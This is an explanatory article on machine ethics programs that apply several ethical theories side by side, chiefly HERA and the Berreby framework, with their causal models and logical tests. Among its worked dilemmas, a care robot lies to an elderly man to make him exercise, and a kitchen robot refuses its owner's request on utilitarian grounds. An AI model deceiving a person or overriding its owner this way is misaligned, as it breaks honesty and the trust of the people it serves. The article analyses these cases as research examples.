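# Machine ethics reasoners that implement several ethical theories side by side

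## What a multi-theory ethical reasoner is and why people build one

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to give programs and robots a way to judge whether actions are right or wrong. Many of its systems apply a single ethical theory. A multi-theory reasoner applies two or more, such as utilitarianism and the ethics of Immanuel Kant, to the same description of a situation and keeps their answers separate. Each theory has its own module, a part of the program that a developer can swap without changing the rest. Two of the main systems appeared in 2017. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library by researchers in Freiburg and Denmark. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) described the other, a framework, in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*.

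The runaway trolley shows what such a program does. A trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, turned this story into a short list of facts that HERA can read:

- There are two options, throwing the switch and refraining.
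- There are two possible consequences, the death of the one and the death of the five. The one dies if the bystander throws the switch, and the five die if the bystander does not.
- Each consequence has a utility, a number stating how good or bad it is. The single death counts −1 and the five deaths −5. If the deaths do not happen, the numbers are +1 and +5.
- By throwing the switch, the bystander intends that the five survive.

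HERA checks both options against each theory and returns a verdict of permissible, forbidden or not applicable for each option. The verdicts form a table with one row per theory and one column per option.

| Module | Throw the switch | Refrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian principle | permissible | forbidden |
| Principle of double effect | permissible | not applicable |
| Pareto principle | permissible | permissible |

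The utilitarian module adds up the values of each option's consequences. Throwing the switch gives −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining gives 1 − 5 = −4, so refraining is forbidden. The Pareto module compares the options consequence by consequence instead of adding. Under each option, someone dies who would live under the other, so neither option beats the other and both are permissible. A bystander may therefore leave the switch alone according to the Pareto module but not according to the utilitarian one.

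The theories can disagree more sharply than this. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) worked through a version of the case on paper, with an automatic track management system in the bystander's place. They argued that the system should switch the track under utilitarianism but abstain under Kantianism, because switching would treat the worker on the side track as a mere means. That reading of Kant is open to dispute, since the worker does nothing to save the five, who would survive just as well if the side track were empty. HERA's double-effect module permits the switch for much the same reason. A verdict depends on both the theory and how somebody translated it into rules.

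### The theories that recur

The same few theories turn up in most of these systems, in versions that differ a little from one program to the next.

- Act utilitarianism permits an option only if no alternative has better consequences overall. The agent's intentions do not count, and neither does the difference between causing harm and allowing it.
- Rule-based duty ethics, or deontology, judges an action by whether it conforms to a rule. If the rule prohibits lying, a lie is wrong whatever good it does. Berreby and colleagues use the prohibition of killing as their example, and their module forbids any action that causes a killing.
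- Kant's ban on using people merely as means requires that anyone whom an action uses as a means also be one of its ends. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics* give the case of Bob, who brings Alice flowers so that Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Alice's happiness is no part of Bob's goal, so Bob uses Alice merely as a means.
- The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, accepts harm as an unintended side effect of a good action if the good is large enough to justify it. It never accepts harm as the goal or as the means. A surgeon who kills one patient to get organs for others fails this test however many the organs save.
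- The Pareto principle permits an option unless some other option is better in at least one respect and worse in none.
- The do-no-harm principle forbids any action that causes a bad consequence. Doing nothing always passes. On the trolley case it forbids the switch and permits refraining, which is the exact reverse of the utilitarian answer.

To apply utilitarianism, someone must first decide which outcomes are valuable. Philosophers call an account of which outcomes are valuable a theory of the Good, and an account of which actions are permissible a theory of the Right. The two can vary independently. One utilitarian may value happiness and another respect for rights, but both choose the option with the highest total value. Berreby and colleagues put the Good and the Right in separate parts of their program so that a user can change either.

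### One theory, one score, or separate modules

Jeremy, a program from 2004, implements a single ethical theory. The user enters the available actions, roughly how much pleasure each would bring to each person, and how likely that pleasure is. Jeremy then returns the action with the greatest net pleasure. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, class it as act utilitarianism. Every standard objection to act utilitarianism therefore applies to Jeremy, and its developers later wrote a second program that follows several duties.

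Other programs combine several moral considerations into one score. Two examples are MedEthEx, which gives advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medication. As Dyoub and colleagues describe them, each duty has a weight, and the program computes how well each action satisfies each duty and chooses the action with the largest weighted sum. These duties belong to one pluralist theory, but the same arithmetic would work on rival theories. It always gives an answer, except when actions tie, but the total hides conflicts between the considerations. An action that serves a patient's welfare well and their autonomy badly can get the same total as one that serves both moderately well.

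A multi-theory reasoner shows where ethical theories conflict but doesn't decide between them. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), which is both a review of earlier systems and a proposal, criticizes one framework with many theories of the Right for this limitation, because it can judge an action by only one principle at a time. A machine that has to act also needs a resolution rule that turns conflicting verdicts into one decision. The rule can be applied after the modules produce their verdicts, so people can still inspect each one.

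### Why keep several theories

Lindner and colleagues gave three reasons for their design. If several principles permit a plan, more people may accept it. If the principles conflict, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate and ask humans what they think is right. Developers can also model different robot personalities by giving robots different moral views.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement between theories is a useful signal. Lindner and colleagues cite a 2017 psychological study, which two of them worked on, in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that participants rated as morally difficult. The results were presented as preliminary, but if they hold up, a robot could use disagreement between two simple modules to recognize when to stop and ask. The HERA group also built a talking robot, IMMANUEL, partly to test their claim that an ethical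 machine should integrate several theories instead of picking "the right one". Their experiments suggested that some people used the robot to reflect on their own moral standpoints, a use of disagreement that doesn't require the machine to make a decision.

Rautenbach and Keet start with the people affected by a machine's decisions. They imagine a kitchen robot whose obese owner asks for another batch of chocolate muffins. A robot that follows ethical egoism, which here means satisfying its owner, bakes them. A utilitarian robot refuses because of the healthcare costs to society. Whichever theory the manufacturer installs, the robot's behaviour will conflict with the views of everyone who holds another. They want to store the ethical theory of a person or business in a file of a few kilobytes and let the machine reason with whichever theory applies, so unlike HERA, it need not apply every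 theory to the same case. *Morality.js*, a programming library on GitHub, is similar in that the programmer gives a solver one agent and one chosen theory, for example divine command theory, on which an action is right if God wills it.

Berreby and colleagues argued that in much earlier work, the programmer had already written the moral answer into the code. One program they discuss forbids intentional killing, but it relies on a line of code that labels an action as an intentional killing. Nothing in the program connects the action to the death. They wanted the program to work out what an action causes and only then apply a theory to the result. Separating the facts from the theories also lets a researcher replace one theory, hold everything else constant and see what changes.

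Another reason to build a multi-theory reasoner is to let software agents judge one another, including agents with different ethics. This was the aim of Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their toy example, an agent named Robin Hood sees Little John give money to Peter. Robin Hood believes that only Paul is poor, and so judges the gift unethical. When the program substitutes Little John's beliefs, that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, the gift is judged ethical. The program can also substitute another agent's moral rules and ethical principles, provided that it stores them as separate components.

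### From logic programs to language models

*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) began this line of work by writing three ethical systems in answer set programming. In this style of programming, the programmer states rules, which can have exceptions, and a solver finds every set of conclusions that fits them. Ganascia tested the systems on an old case in which a murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and you know.

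The Aristotelian program looks for the least unjust action. With only the rules that lying and murder are both bad, it returned as many solutions in which you tell the truth as solutions in which you lie. The truthful solutions disappeared only after Ganascia added a rule that a lie is better than a murder. The Kantian program concluded that you must tell the truth, because if everyone adopted a right to lie, nobody could trust anyone. The third program followed Benjamin Constant, Kant's contemporary and critic, who held that you do not owe the truth to someone who does not deserve it, and it returned the lie. Ganascia had to describe the act of telling differently in the Kantian and Constant programs, because only Constant's version depended on who was being spoken to. The programs were therefore not yet modules that could share one description of the situation.

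Cointe and colleagues came closer in 2016. Their agent tests every available action against several principles, each of which returns true or false, and then chooses an action using a preference order over the principles. In the Robin Hood demonstration, the agent evaluates eleven actions against six principles and chooses to give to Paul. The six principles are simple rules about whether an action is moral, desired or both. Cointe and colleagues call them naive, so the contribution was more the architecture than the ethics.

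The 2017 systems put recognisable philosophical theories into that kind of structure. Lindner and colleagues applied three principles to three dilemmas. Berreby and colleagues, funded by the same French grant as Cointe's group, applied eight to a choice between three medical treatments. The Kantian module added to HERA in 2018 needed a different kind of model. According to the Edinburgh slides, HERA's utility-based models list utilities and intentions, while its Kantian models list goals and the people an action affects.

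Later work moved from single choices to plans made of many actions. HERA gained a format for moral planning, and other researchers built planners on hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of judging a present choice from the standpoint of each possible outcome. Research on causality continued, for instance in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), which also uses answer set programming. The most recent versions use language models, either as the modules or as agents that consult the modules.

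### How rare the design was, and what still runs

The systems from 2016 and 2017 used more than one ethical theory, although Rautenbach and Keet wrote in 2020 that every existing design used at most one. Their mistake is understandable. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers describing 48 machines. About half of the machines used a single type of theory. About a quarter were hybrids of two or more types, and roughly half of those hybrids made one theory dominant, usually a deontological one. A little under 10% were configurable, meaning that they provided a framework and let the user choose the theory.

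The survey's categories do not correspond exactly to modular design. HERA and the Berreby framework are listed as hybrids with no dominant theory, along with systems that run on neural networks, while Cointe's and Ganascia's programs are listed as configurable. Not all nine papers in these two groups keep their theories in separable modules. Tolmeijer and colleagues called the share of multi-theory approaches surprisingly low and found no evidence that hybrids were becoming more common. They also found that over half of all the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one. The survey classed HERA as having no evaluation and the Berreby framework as offering example scenarios.

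Most of the software from this period has aged. HERA's Python package, *ethics*, was first released in April 2017 and had a burst of releases in 2019, according to piwheels' *ethics* page. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, dates the last one to 4 October 2019. The Edinburgh slides refer students instead to GitHub, where HERA's developers keep a Python and a Prolog version. The *Software* page of the French project ETHICAA offers the Robin Hood agent and a double-effect trolley program, both from 2015. The trolley program needs version 3 of the solver Clingo, which was replaced long ago. The code that Berreby and colleagues printed in their paper uses the same old notation for sums, so anyone running it on a current solver will have to rewrite parts of it.

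ErisML/DEME is a newer package on PyPI, and its automated checks use Python 3.12, released in late 2023. It has swappable "ethics modules", including a baseline module for matters such as rights, consent and privacy. It also has a questionnaire that turns a stakeholder's answers to scenarios into a profile. An AI agent can call the package as an outside tool to evaluate its options before acting.

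## Describing the situation in a shared causal model

A module can evaluate a situation only after someone has described it in a form the program can read. This description, the shared causal model, lists the available actions, their possible consequences and the causal links between them. HERA's model is a short list of true-or-false variables joined by equations. The Berreby framework instead simulates events step by step and then traces which events led to which.

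### Writing a causal agency model

Lindner and colleagues call HERA's format a causal agency model and define it as a list of six items, (A, C, F, I, u, W). For the runaway trolley, a modeller fills them in like this:

1. A is the set of action variables. Here a1 is throwing the switch and a2 is refraining.
2. C is the set of consequence variables. Here c1 is the death of the one person on the side track and c2 is the death of the five.
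3. F is the set of causal equations, one for each consequence. The sign := means "is true exactly when". The equations are c1 := a1 and c2 := not a1.
4. I gives the intentions that go with each action. For throwing the switch they are {a1, not c2}: the bystander means to throw it and means the five to survive. The set must include the action itself, must not contradict itself, and may contain only consequences that the action influences.
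5. u gives the utilities, which are whole numbers. Here u(c1) = −1, u(c2) = −5, u(not c1) = +1 and u(not c2) = +5.
6. W is the set of options. Each option makes exactly one action true and the others false.

HERA then solves the equations for each option in turn. If a1 is true, then c1 is true and c2 is false, so the one person dies and the five live.

The utilitarian module doesn't need the positive utilities for deaths avoided. Without them, the two options would score −1 and −5 instead of 4 and −4, and the ranking would be the same. The double-effect module does need them, because it permits an action only if the agent intends something good. The survival of the five counts as good only because "not c2" has a positive utility.

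Equations can refer to other consequences as well as to actions, so they can form loops. For example, no combination of true and false satisfies both c1 := c2 and c2 := not c1. Two combinations satisfy c1 := c2 and c2 := c1, and the model doesn't determine which one happens. HERA therefore accepts only acyclic models, in which no variable depends on itself through a chain of others. The program can then compute the consequences that depend only on actions, next those that depend on consequences it has already computed, and so on, and it always gets exactly one result. This restriction means the format can't directly represent feedback, such as two people who each get angrier because the other is angry.

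### Interventions and the but-for test

Some ethical theories depend on what an action causes, and not only on what is true after it. HERA decides this with the but-for test, under which a cause is an event without which the effect would not have happened. The program applies the test by an external intervention: it forces a variable to be true or false, ignores that variable's own equation, and solves the other equations again. Write M for the model, w for the chosen option, M with the subscript ¬y for the model after y has become false by force, and ⊨ for "makes true". Then y is a but-for cause of φ under option w if two conditions hold:

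- M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ. Both y and φ are in fact true.
- M_{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ. If y is false by force, φ is false too.

The 2017 definition of an intervention, taken literally, leaves all the other variables at their old values, so nothing could cause anything else. The worked examples solve the equations again after an intervention, and *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives a definition that matches the examples.

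Lindner and colleagues encoded three cases. The first is the trolley problem. In the second, a boat carrying four people is about to sink under their weight, and the crew can save three of them by throwing the biggest person into the sea. In the third, a care robot tries to get the elderly and unmotivated Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails, and he starts exercising. In each case, a2 is the option of refraining.

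| | Trolley | Sinking boat | Care robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action a1 | throw the switch | throw the biggest person into the sea | lie to Mr Smith |
| Consequences | c1: the one dies; c2: the five die | c1: the boat sinks; c2: the biggest person dies; c3: the other three die | c1: false belief; c2: motivation; c3: regular exercise; c4: health |
| Equations | c1 := a1; c2 := not a1 | c1 := not a1; c2 := a1 or c1; c3 := c1 | c1 := a1; c2 := c1; c3 := c2; c4 := c3 |
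| Utilities | c1 −1; c2 −5; not c1 +1; not c2 +5 | c2 −1; c3 −3; not c2 +1; not c3 +3 | c1 −1; c4 +5; not c4 −5 |
| Intended with a1 | a1, not c2 | a1, not c3 | a1, c4 |

The two cases differ under the but-for test. In the trolley case, throwing the switch causes the one death, because c1 becomes false if a1 is forced to be false. The five do not depend on that death to survive, since they still live if c1 is forced to be false while a1 stays true. In the care robot case, the good result does depend on the harm. If Mr Smith does not form the false belief, he is not motivated, does not exercise and does not become healthy. The harm is therefore a means to the good result, which the principle of double effect prohibits.

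The but-for test gives a stranger result for the boat, where throwing the biggest person into the sea to drown does not count as a cause of that person's death. If the crew throws the person into the sea, c2 is true. If a1 is forced to be false, the boat sinks, so c2 is still true.

### Simulating events

Berreby and colleagues describe the situation in two layers, neither of which contains any ethics. An action model simulates what happens, and a causal model uses the simulation to record what led to what. Both consist of rules in answer set programming, the style that Ganascia used in 2007. A rule has the form "head :- body" and means that the head is true if everything in the body is. In a body, "not" before a statement means that the program cannot derive that statement. This allows rules to have exceptions. For example, a program can conclude that a bird flies, then drop that conclusion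 when someone adds that the bird is a penguin. The solver finds sets of conclusions, called answer sets, which contain only what the rules support.

The action model is a version of the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about change that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It contains fluents, which are facts that can change over time, and events, which change them. Each event has preconditions and effects. An action occurs if its preconditions hold and an agent performs it. An automatic event occurs as soon as its preconditions hold, by the rule

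`occurs(S,U,T) :- possible(S,U,T), auto(U).`

An automatic event U occurs at time T in simulation S if it is possible at that time. The program uses S to simulate each option separately. Most fluents stay true until an event ends them.

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015), which presents an earlier version of the group's framework, already described the trolley problem in this form. It divides the tracks into numbered sections. The train starts at section 0 of the main track, the five people stand at section 4, and the one person stands at section 3 of the side track. The modeller specifies that the switch moves the train to the side track, that a train runs on to the next section, and that a train crashes into people on the same section and kills them. No rule connects the switch directly to a death, so the solver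 derives the connection from these rules. The agent throws the switch at time 0, the train runs along the side track at times 1, 2 and 3, and it hits the one person at time 4.

The printed output also shows how easily such a model can contain errors. At time 1 the train is on both tracks, because the switch and the train's ordinary forward movement both take effect at time 0. A priority between events then stops the train from continuing along the main track, so the error is harmless here.

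HERA's equation c1 := a1 skips all this, because the modeller has already worked out where the trolley will go. The equation is shorter and easier to check, but a new track layout needs new equations. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, which continues Berreby's work, argues for simulating the trolley's movement. If a program treats the death as a built-in effect of pulling the lever, pulling the lever becomes intrinsically bad, much like shooting someone. HERA mostly avoids this by giving the death its own variable. Another shortcut is to compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people on the track before the trolley turned, the program would attribute that death to the bystander too.

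The causal layer needs only two definitions. A fluent is a consequence of an event if the event made it true. An event is a consequence of a fluent if the fluent was one of its preconditions and the event occurred. The program links these steps into chains. In the group's medical example, a treatment called Gamma kills 30 patients out of 100, and their organs save 30 others. The modeller gives the killing a beneficial effect on patients, and the program derives a chain from the treatment through the deaths to the cures. The double-effect module can then identify the deaths as a means without anyone having labelled them as one.

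Events that do not happen need separate treatment. In the 2015 version, an event prevents another if it removes something the other needs, everything else the other needs is in place, and the other never occurs. The second condition stops the program from crediting a driver who brakes on an empty road with preventing a collision.

### Two notions of cause

The boat example shows a known weakness of the but-for test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw was not a cause by the but-for test.

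Halpern's remedy is to let the test hold some variables at their actual values while it changes the suspected cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. In the boat case, the boat does not sink when the crew throws the biggest person overboard, so c1 is false. If c1 is held false and a1 is changed to false, c2 becomes false, so throwing the person overboard counts as a cause of the death. The choice of test can therefore change a verdict, since a do-no-harm module would permit throwing the person overboard under the but-for test and forbid it under Halpern's definition.

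Lindner and colleagues knew of Halpern's work but set the richer definitions aside as irrelevant to their purposes. That is hard to accept for the boat case, where they use the but-for test to explain a verdict. Lindner and Bentzen are more open about the problem and say that their definition cannot handle the case of an agent who shoots someone already dying of poison. A better definition would not require a new format. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) uses a definition from de Lima and Lorini, who showed that it is equivalent to Halpern's on acyclic models, and HERA's models are all acyclic.

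Berreby and colleagues reject the but-for test as a definition of cause. They count Suzy's throw as a cause because it started the chain that ended in a broken bottle, whatever Billy would have done. In the boat case, the same approach would count the throw as a cause of the death, but it leaves out the morally relevant fact that the person was going to die anyway.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, put this information back as a second step. Their program first finds the causal chains and then simulates alternatives to ask four questions about each choice and its outcome:

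- Would the outcome have failed to occur if the agent had chosen otherwise and everything else had stayed the same?
- Was this choice the only way to bring the outcome about?
- Was the outcome unavoidable without this choice?
- Did this choice make the outcome unavoidable?

For the boat, the answers would be that the throw caused the death and that the death would have happened even without the throw. A but-for test gives a single yes or no, so it can't report both facts separately. The 2018 version also distinguishes causing from enabling. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm.

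*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* uses another definition, the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for questions of liability. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. In the paper's example, a village loses its drinking water after two factories, one making speakers and the other medicines, discharge waste into a lake. Either discharge is enough to overwhelm the village's treatment plant. By the but-for test, neither factory caused the harm. By the NESS test, both did if they discharged at the same time, and only the speaker factory did if it discharged first. The paper uses the NESS test rather than Halpern's approach because Halpern's interventions can describe situations that the model's own equations rule out, such as an accurate throw that fails to hit.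 The plain but-for test is a poor choice for a machine that acts alongside other agents, because cases with several sufficient causes are common there.

### Choices that the modeller has to make

**Refraining.** HERA treats refraining as an action that appears in no equation, so it never causes anything. Giving it a separate variable is useful when there are more than two options, because "not a1" would then be true of several of them. It also preserves the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which some theories need. The drawback is that a theory can permit letting someone die. In a case from Lindner and Bentzen, Bob leaves Alice to drown, and their Kantian principle permits both rescuing and refraining. To require the rescue, they had to add a principle that favours actions whose goals benefit the most people. The 2018 Berreby model instead treats an omission as an event with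 its own causal effects. An omission occurs when an agent could have performed an action but did not, and its effects are the opposite of that action's. For example, omitting to turn off a light causes it to stay on. This suits a program meant to assign responsibility, since people blame a bystander who watches a child drown. Omissions can still be told apart from actions in theories that treat the two differently.

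A modeller can attach negative value to an act or to its result. In the care-robot case, the −1 is attached to the false belief, as a consequentialist would want, but Lindner and colleagues note that a modeller with deontological views could attach it to the lie itself. Attaching it to the result explains what is bad about lying and allows the program to derive that the bad thing is a means. Attaching it to the act makes a lie wrong even if nobody believes it. The choice can decide the verdict, which makes it difficult to claim that the model is ethically neutral. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney, describes a deontological module that permits any action with no negative value of its own. It permits pulling the lever in a trolley case, contrary to many textbooks. A modeller can get the textbook answer by giving the lever-pull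 a negative utility. Lindner and Möllney consider this justified if the modeller thinks that pulling the lever and causing the death are the same thing.

**How finely to divide outcomes.** HERA's boat model has one variable for the death of the biggest person. Lindner and colleagues say that separate consequences for the two options, as in the trolley case, would be incorrect because this person dies either way. That is reasonable if only the loss of life matters. Someone who thinks that being thrown overboard is a different wrong from drowning with the others could use two variables, "killed by the crew" := a1 and "drowned with the boat" := c1. The throw would then be a but-for cause of a death, and the Pareto module would no longer forbid the crew to refrain, because refraining would now be better in one respect. No calculation settles such a dispute, because the choice of variables is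 partly subjective, as Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) explain in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. After a car crash, for example, an engineer may point to the road design and a sociologist to the pub nearby, and there is an acceptable model for each. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle people can check them.

In HERA, the modeller lists what the agent intends. The equations cannot supply this, since one bystander may throw the switch to save the five and another to kill the one. But the program cannot check the list, and a robot's manufacturer has an obvious interest in describing the robot's intentions favourably. In the Berreby framework, the modeller also states an aim for the Kantian module. For double effect, the framework instead infers intention from the causal chain, counting an agent as intending whatever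 serves as a means. This removes the need to trust the modeller, but it misses the intention of a bystander who throws the switch out of hatred for the one person on the side track, because that death leads to nothing further. Berreby and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they handled intention only implicitly.

### What the format leaves out

The 2017 causal agency model does not represent the people whom an action affects. A utility of −5 records how bad an outcome is but not for whom, so a theory cannot be used to check whether a person who is harmed also benefits. Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian version adds a list of persons and a relation specifying which actions and consequences affect each of them, and whether the effect is good or bad. Their trolley example has six survival variables, one per person, whereas the 2017 model had two variables for deaths. They also added background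 variables for circumstances outside the agent's control. In their example, pressing a switch turns on the light only if the bulb is not broken.

The Kantian version has goals in place of utilities and intentions, so anyone who wants both a utilitarian and a Kantian verdict on the same case has to supply two sets of annotations. The modules can still share the actions, consequences and equations.

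People also have to write these models by hand. A HERA model is a short text file, and Lindner and Bentzen's example of a man considering suicide takes seven entries. The effort goes into deciding what to include. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* gives the example of compulsory vaccination, where the moral question changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group. A program cannot take these facts into account if the modeller left them out. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raised the same concern about HERA and added that an agent cannot revise its causal graph when it encounters new information or a new environment. Lindner and colleagues had offered a partial answer in models whose utilities are uncertain and change with evidence, but the equations in those models stay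 fixed.

Language models can now write some of the formal description of a situation. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma-4 31B reads a passage of text, picks out the ethical dilemmas, and translates each into logical constraints for Z3, a program that checks whether constraints can all be true together. The constraints cover the facts of the story and two competing duties. They do not record which action would lead to which result, so a HERA module could not use them. The model is also instructed to make the two duties contradict each other where possible, so some of the conflict may come from the encoding rather than the story.

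## Writing each ethical theory as a module

With the shared causal model in place, a programmer can write an ethical theory as a test on it. In HERA the test is a logical formula, and an option is permissible if the formula is true of it. Berreby and colleagues write rules that derive which actions are impermissible, and every other action counts as permissible.

### HERA's tests on consequences, intentions and acts

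The utilitarian module adds up the utilities of everything that is true under an option. Let cons(w) be the set of consequences that happen under option w, together with the negations of those that do not. Option w is permissible if and only if

u(cons(w)) ≥ u(cons(v)) for every available option v.

An option is permissible if no other option has a higher total, so two options that tie for the highest total are both permissible. The total includes the values of consequences but not of actions, so if a modeller assigns the −1 for lying to the lie itself instead of the false belief, it is not counted.

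The Pareto module never adds. Lindner and colleagues call a consequence good if its utility is positive and bad if it is negative, and they say that option w dominates option v if three conditions hold:

1. Every good consequence of v is also true under w.
2. Option w has a good consequence that v lacks, or v has a bad consequence that w lacks.
3. Every bad consequence of w is also true under v.

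An option is permissible unless another option dominates it. The size of the utilities does not matter, so an option that saves a thousand people and breaks a window does not dominate one that lets them all die and leaves the window intact.

The double-effect module needs intentions and causes as well. Write c ⇝ d for "c is a but-for cause of d". An action a is permissible if it meets five conditions:

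1. u(a) ≥ 0. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. Whenever the agent intends c, u(c) ≥ 0. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. The agent intends some c with u(c) > 0. There is something good that the agent is trying to achieve.
4. No bad c and good d exist such that c ⇝ d. No harm is a means to a good.
5. The utilities of the action's direct consequences add up to more than zero. A direct consequence is anything of which the action is a but-for cause.

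Throwing the switch in the trolley case directly causes one death and the survival of five, so the sum in condition 5 is −1 + 5 = 4. In HERA, refraining causes nothing and the agent intends nothing by it except refraining, so it fails conditions 3 and 5 if they are applied literally. Lindner and colleagues instead enter "not applicable" for those conditions in their verdict table, which is sensible because the module would otherwise forbid every decision to do nothing.

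The simplest module is action-based duty, which consists only of condition 1, u(a) ≥ 0. It appears in University of Edinburgh slides as action-focused deontology, alongside an intention-focused version and the Kantian module. Lindner and Möllney's definition contains a misprint. The inequality in their clause for "bad" is reversed, which would make the module forbid good acts and permit bad ones.

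Lindner and Möllney also give the formula for do-no-harm: for every consequence c, if c is bad, then the action a is not a but-for cause of c. Harm may exist after the action as long as the action did not cause it.

A more lenient principle, do-no-instrumental-harm, accepts harm as a side effect but not as a means to the agent's goal. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, define it for whole plans. For a single action, the test deletes a harm from the action's effects and works out the outcome again. If the goal is no longer achieved, the harm was a means. Their example is the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which the only way to stop a trolley from killing five people is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. Without the effect "man dead on the track", the trolley kills the five, so the man's death is a means. In the ordinary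 trolley case, the five survive whether or not the one person dies, so that death is a side effect.

Lindner and colleagues found a case in which do-no-instrumental-harm forbids an action that do-no-harm permits. Suppose an action makes p and h true, and h is harmful. An outside event then brings about the agent's goal if p and h are both true or both false, and it makes h true in any case. The harm happens whatever the agent does, so do-no-harm permits the action. But if the test deletes h from the action's effects, p and h no longer match and the goal fails. The harm therefore counts as a means, so do-no-instrumental-harm forbids the action.

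In the 2019 version, double effect uses the duty module as its first condition and do-no-instrumental-harm as its fourth. This saves work, but a programmer who edits the duty module also changes double effect, so the modules are not fully independent.

### Persons, means and ends

None of these tests mentions a person. The Kantian module does, and Lindner and Bentzen write its causal agency model as a list of eight items (A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W). Besides the actions A, background variables B, consequences C, equations F and options W, it contains:

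- G gives each action a set of goals.
- P lists the persons who count morally, including the agent.
- K records who is affected and how. An entry such as (amputate, Bob, −) means that the amputation affects Bob negatively.

Kant gave several formulations of his supreme moral rule, the categorical imperative. Lindner and Bentzen turned the second, which forbids using people merely as means, into a condition that if an action treats someone as a means, it must also treat that person as an end.

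An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none of its goals affects that person negatively. For "treats as a means" they offer two definitions:

- Under Reading 1, the action causes something that affects the person, and this in turn causes one of the agent's goals. The "something" may be the action itself.
- Under Reading 2, it is enough that the action directly causes something that affects the person, whether or not this helps the agent reach a goal.

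The action is permissible if Means(p) → End(p) is true for every person p.

The two readings give opposite verdicts on the trolley case, the best-known case in the field. The death of the person on the side track does nothing to save the five. Under Reading 1, the bystander therefore does not treat that person as a means, and pulling the lever is permissible. Under Reading 2, the bystander does treat that person as a means, and pulling the lever is forbidden because no goal benefits that person. Lindner and Bentzen consider Reading 1 closer to ordinary usage and Reading 2 closer to what some people expect from Kantian ethics. They leave the choice to the modeller, so in practice HERA has two Kantian modules.

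In another of their cases, Bob wants to kill himself to escape pain. The suicide treats him as a means because it affects him and causes his goal, death. Death does not benefit him, because he no longer exists, so the act does not treat him as an end and is forbidden. If Bob instead has a leg amputated in order to survive, the causal structure is the same, but the goal benefits him and the act is permissible. Double effect is stricter here because it never accepts a bad means.

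In the flowers case from the Edinburgh slides, Bob uses Alice merely as a means to please Celia. He can make his gift permissible by adding Alice's happiness to his goals, without changing anything else in the model. Nobody suffers in either version, and utilitarianism and double effect would permit both. Lindner and Bentzen point out that the principle against using people merely as a means is therefore demanding. A taxi passenger must count the driver's earnings among the goals of the trip, and somebody fighting off a murderer must have the goal that the murderer stays out of jail.

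Kant also recognised wider duties, such as the duty to help others. Lindner and Bentzen cover these with the meritorious principle, the extra principle that made rescuing Alice from drowning a requirement. The principle does not cover Kant's example of wasted talent, in which Bob could become a great artist but prefers an easy life. Bob uses nobody by being lazy, and both of his possible goals benefit only him. The modeller could add people who would enjoy his art, but Lindner and Bentzen reject this because Kant considered developing one's talents a duty to oneself.

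Berreby and colleagues express the same formulation of Kant's rule in a single line of code. It forbids an action if any event the action causes involves at least one person and is not the action's aim. Side effects therefore count, as in Reading 2. But the rule checks whether the event is an aim, whereas Lindner and Bentzen check whether the person gains from a goal. This makes the Berreby rule stricter in some cases. For example, it forbids surgery that causes pain on the way to recovery, because the pain involves the patient and is not the aim. In other cases the rule is far too lenient. It permits a murder whose only aim is the victim's death, provided that the murder affects nobody else. Lindner and Bentzen's module forbids this murder because its goal affects the victim negatively.

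### Kant's universal-law test

The first formulation of Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on maxims, or principles of action, that they could will as a universal law. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, expressed it in a logic of obligation and implemented it in Isabelle, a program that builds and checks proofs. Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G." A maxim is effective if the goal comes about exactly when the agent adopts the maxim. It is prohibited if it stops being effective once everyone adopts it.

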